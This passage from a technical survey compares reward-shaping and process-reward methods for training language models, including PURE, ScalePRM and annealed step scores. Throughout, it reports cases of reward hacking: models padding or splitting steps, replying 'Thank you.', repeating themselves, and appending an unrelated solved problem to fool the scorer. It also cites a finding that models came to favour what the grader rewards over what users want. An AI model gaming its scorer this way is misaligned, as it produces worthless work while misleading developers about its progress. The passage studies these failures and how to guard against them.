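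In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for language models, using a large model to guide the training of a small one. Adding the change in the large model's state value, V(s′) − V(s), to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but adding its log probability or action value for each token can change it.

An action score can serve as a potential if the bonus is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The terms in between cancel again, but the one left over now depends on the first action:

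Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

At the robot's junction, the learned values are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, and the predicted ratings are −0.5, 1.0 and 0.0. Using the ratings as potentials changes the values to 1.5, −0.6 and 0.2, so going ahead, which the trainer recommended, now ranks last. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action, as Q augmentation does.

One published method wrongly omitted this correction. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning the potential from arbitrary advice while the agent trains, and claimed that no correction was needed if the potential started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the correction must use the current potential, not the starting one. They tested both versions on a grid of four squares, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method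 never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, while the corrected version did.

The correction removed most of the benefit of the advice. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. The potential kept growing in size, so the correction subtracted more than the earlier bonuses had added.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore took the advice out of the reward and used it only to bias the choice of action, with a weight that fades to zero. In the four-square grid, the agent found the shortest route with both the good and the bad adviser. The best fading period there was 50 episodes for the good adviser and 5 for the bad one. In a larger grid and on the cart-pole task, good advice made learning faster.

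Newer methods keep the action-dependent bonus but correct it. Bahrpeyma describes one by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus again before the episode ends. Without discounting, an agent that collects three bonuses of 1 then receives −3. The bonuses add up to zero on every path, but the agent still gets the early hints. A later version uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust each bonus, so that an action with a lower task value stays lower after the bonus is added. On Montezuma's Revenge, this version kept the benefit of the bonuses, which the earlier corrections had lost. The bonuses in these studies rewarded exploration, so we don't yet know how well the corrections work with a model of people's ratings.

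### Sums and minimums: PURE

All these safeguards depend on a task reward that defines the best policy. A language model that learns only from step scores has no such reward, so the rule for combining the scores becomes part of its training objective.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared two rules in *Stop Summation*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for solution steps. The model evaluated finished solutions well. Given 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH test, it picked a correct one for 62.6% of problems, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer.

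The usual rule in reinforcement learning gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If step w has the lowest score in a solution, the return of step t is

Gₜ = the score of step w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The reasoning is that one wrong step is enough to ruin a proof. Later steps get zero because they cannot change which step was worst. In practice, the program uses a smooth version that multiplies each score rᵢ by exp(−rᵢ/T)/Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T), with T = 0.1, which gives the lowest score nearly all the weight. It then adds up the results as usual.

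Suppose a solution has three steps that each score +1. A fourth step that also scores +1 lifts the sum from 3 to 4 but leaves the minimum at 1. The table compares the two rules, and the plain average, on some other invented responses:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with one step of padding | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
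| Solution with an error | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| The same with three steps of padding | 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.67 | −1 |
| "Thank you.", which the scorer overrates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Summing the step scores ranks a padded wrong solution above a correct one without padding. Taking the minimum step score instead removes the reward for padding, but a short, irrelevant reply can still score as high as a correct solution.

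An example from Cheng and colleagues' training runs shows how summing scores changes the model's behaviour. The model wrote three planning steps, scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, then six calculation steps, scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. If each step is credited with the sum of scores from that step to the end of the solution, the planning steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every calculation step gets a negative total, so the update makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. Under the strict minimum, the first seven steps get −0.70 and the last two get zero, so no part of the failed solution becomes more likely.

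Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. They used step scores alone, checked final answers alone, or step scores for all problems plus checked answers for one problem in ten. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests, using the minimum wherever step scores were involved:

| Starting model | Before training | Step scores | Checked answers | Step scores and 10% checked answers |
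|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. When training used the sum of the step scores instead of their minimum, it collapsed at training step 25, whether or not it also used checked answers. By training step 80, accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below that of the untrained model.

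The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the combined method scored 82.5%, nine more correct answers than the 60% scored with either reward alone. On the other four tests, the three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. Results from the other two starting models are better evidence that the checked answers helped, because their gains of 2 and 3 points came from several tests.

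Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best saved version, so their results don't show what happened later in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on step scores alone, was exploiting the scorer by training step 270, as its step scores rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run without checked answers, and anyone training without them would not know when to stop.

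### Three exploits and a sudden collapse

Cheng and colleagues saw the scorer exploited in three ways:

- The model only planned and never solved the problem. This came from summing, as in the example with nine steps.
- The model put its whole solution into one very long step. This came from subtracting an average score once per step, which penalised solutions with more steps. Subtracting it per token instead solved the problem.
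- The model wrote no solution at all. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty.

The last exploit, an empty reply such as "Thank you.", appeared when the reward was the minimum of the step scores. Under this rule, an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it, so the policy has an incentive to leave steps out. The scorer also reads from left to right, so it scores "Thank you." without information about whether anything follows. Checking answers removed this exploit because an empty reply is never correct.

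Checking answers did not prevent every failure. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept answer checking for a tenth of the problems. Until step 360, every long, repetitive solution was wrong. At step 361, some repetitive solutions ended in the right answer, and the checker accepted them. By step 365, the model had learned to repeat itself and accuracy had collapsed.

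The researchers then gave repetitive solutions a reward of zero, even when the answer was right. This hardly helped, because the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. The process reward model also missed them, since the human-labelled solutions contained nothing similar. The result comes from a single run with an unusually large weight, so it does not show how often such collapses happen at normal settings.

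Later studies repeat the main pattern. *Linking Process to Outcome* found that under two ordinary kinds of process reward model, scores rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. A scorer that tied each step's score to the probability of a correct final answer avoided this. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE's minimum with new scorers, with mixed results. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did 4 points better with rewards from a scorer trained without labels than with rewards based on checked answers. But two larger models exploited a scorer trained with labels so fast that the researchers could not evaluate them. How long the minimum delays the problem depends on the scorer and the model.

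Taking the extreme value can also cause problems in training the scorer itself. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn step scores from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. When they judged each chain by its worst step, the scorer soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where the answer was visible. A smoother weighting that gave every step some influence worked better.

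### Splitting, merging and appending: ScalePRM

Cheng and colleagues suggested that a scorer that can write out its reasoning might be harder to exploit. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer of this kind in *ScalePRM*. It assesses each step in writing, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution. To produce the training labels, another language model judged every solution 16 times, and each step received the majority label. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves, and their labels matched the majority label for 89% of those steps.

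They used the scorer to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, and tried several ways of turning its judgements into a reward. Each could be exploited unless the researchers added restrictions:

| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| The final verdict, with no rules about format | Add an unrelated problem that it could solve |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Split simple steps into many |
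| +1 or −1 for each step, divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |
| The final verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | Write more and more steps |

Step inflation occurs because the reward depends on the share of steps that are correct. If two of a solution's four steps are wrong, that share is 0.5. Adding six trivial correct steps raises it to 0.8, which increases the reward by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 without correcting either mistake. In one example, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several lines.

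Dividing the reward by the number of steps led to the opposite behaviour. A single step marked correct receives the full reward of 1, while each step in a ten-step solution receives 0.1. The model therefore put everything in one step, and the scorer usually marked the first part of it as correct.

The appended problems did the most damage. The model tried the given problem, then added a different one with a correct solution, and the scorer graded the solution to the added problem. Rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by accepting only responses with one marked answer and nothing after it.

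With these format rules, a model trained on the final verdict alone averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on checked answers. On three of the tests, applying the verdict only to steps whose marks agreed with it scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. That rule needs a penalty on the number of steps, because the scorer found few errors in very long solutions.

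These results suggest that more complex scorers can be exploited too. The researchers found each exploit by watching it happen and then wrote a rule against it. The format rules cover the exploits seen with this model, and another model may produce others.

### A fixed weight and a fading weight

The same trade-off appears outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The four types of task were choosing shots, putting them in order, cutting them to length, and adding sound and transitions. The last type, Fine Cut, was by far the longest, at about 87 turns per attempt for the untrained model.

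One language model scored each turn, and fixed rules, a different language model or both scored the final video. The weight β on the turns' advantages stayed at 0.5 throughout one run. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten, and remained there for the last 20.

The researchers tested each trained model four times on 81 tasks from six films that it had not seen:

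| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off before finishing | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Step scores with fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Step scores with weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, step scores kept rising while the outcome score fell after update 30. The scorer gave high scores to turns in which the model looked at the footage, reasoned and corrected itself. These habits helped early on, but the model went on collecting evidence until it ran out of turns and never delivered a video, so an attempt could fail without any bad turn.

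Fine Cut is an exception, because even the fixed weight did better there than outcomes alone. A scorer that judged the untrained model's turns found good and bad turns much more mixed in this task than in the others, so crediting each turn separately probably helped more here. Fine Cut also accounts for almost nine-tenths of the annealed run's overall advantage over outcome-only training. The two methods were about equal on the three shorter types of task.

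Annealing did not remove all the effects of the step scores. After 20 updates without them, the model still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes, and it ran out of turns more often. Zhao and colleagues also chose the fading period after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so their result shows that a well-timed reduction can work, but not how to find the right time on a new task.

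Some researchers question whether long tasks need step scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Sullivan and Koller that outcome-only GRPO already gives steps credit implicitly. They also cite Pu and colleagues, who argue that outcomes are enough if the agent explores widely. The results on the three shorter tasks fit this view, but the result on Fine Cut does not.

### Matching the remedy to the error

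Each remedy removes a particular way of profiting from a wrong score:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling bonuses | Collecting a bonus repeatedly | A bad potential slows learning, and plain action scores do not qualify |
| Minimum score | Padding with highly rated steps | Short or empty replies, and errors that the scorer overrates |
| Annealing | Any error, once the task reward takes over | Habits learned earlier, and fading too soon or too late |
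| KL penalty | Behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows | Exploits that are already common, and a weak penalty |
| Checked outcomes | High scores for failed attempts | Bad solutions that pass the check |
| Fresh ratings | New behaviour that the scorer has never seen | Mistakes that the raters themselves repeat |

Annealing and bonuses that cancel out both need a reliable task reward. With such a reward, annealing is easier to apply to a rating model because it can use Ĥ's action scores directly, without converting them into a potential. When people's judgements are the only goal, neither method helps much because there is no separate best policy to preserve.

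A KL penalty works without a task reward, but its strength matters. Cheng et al. and Rahman et al. both used a coefficient of 0.001, which is equivalent to a weight β of 1,000 on the score. Suppose the reference model answers a mathematics problem with "Thank you." once in a million attempts. A policy that always gives this answer has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 from the reference model. If the penalty applies to the whole response, it subtracts only 0.001 × 13.8 ≈ 0.014 from the score, so the policy can gain from giving this answer even if the reward model overrates it only slightly.

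At β = 10, the penalty on the same reply would be 1.4 units, more than a scorer with a range from 0 to 1 could offset. But a correct solution that the reference model finds once in a thousand attempts would be penalized by up to 0.69, so the stronger penalty would also hold back real improvement. It would be less effective against step splitting or repetition if the reference model already does these fairly often. Neither study tested a stronger penalty, so the failures they report show only that a weak one is not enough.

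Checking answers has the best direct evidence, because in PURE checking a tenth of them was enough to stop the empty replies. It works because an exploit of any kind gains nothing if it leads to a wrong answer. It doesn't stop exploits that still reach a right answer, such as the repetitive solutions that passed the check. A more general risk is that the model learns to aim for whatever it believes the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) found that later versions of a model from one training run more often chose what they believed their grader would reward over what users or developers wanted.

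Fresh ratings address the cause most directly. A scorer that overrates "Thank you." was probably never trained on ratings of it as a solution, and a few negative ratings could correct it. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the scorer on the policy's current output, and Rahman and colleagues suggest training the scorer and policy together, but neither group tested its proposal. New ratings help only if the raters recognise the fault and the ratings arrive in time. Cheng and colleagues' late collapse took five updates, so a new batch of ratings every few hundred updates would have come too late. With a small set of checked outcomes, researchers could at least see when the learned score rises while the results get worse, and stop training.
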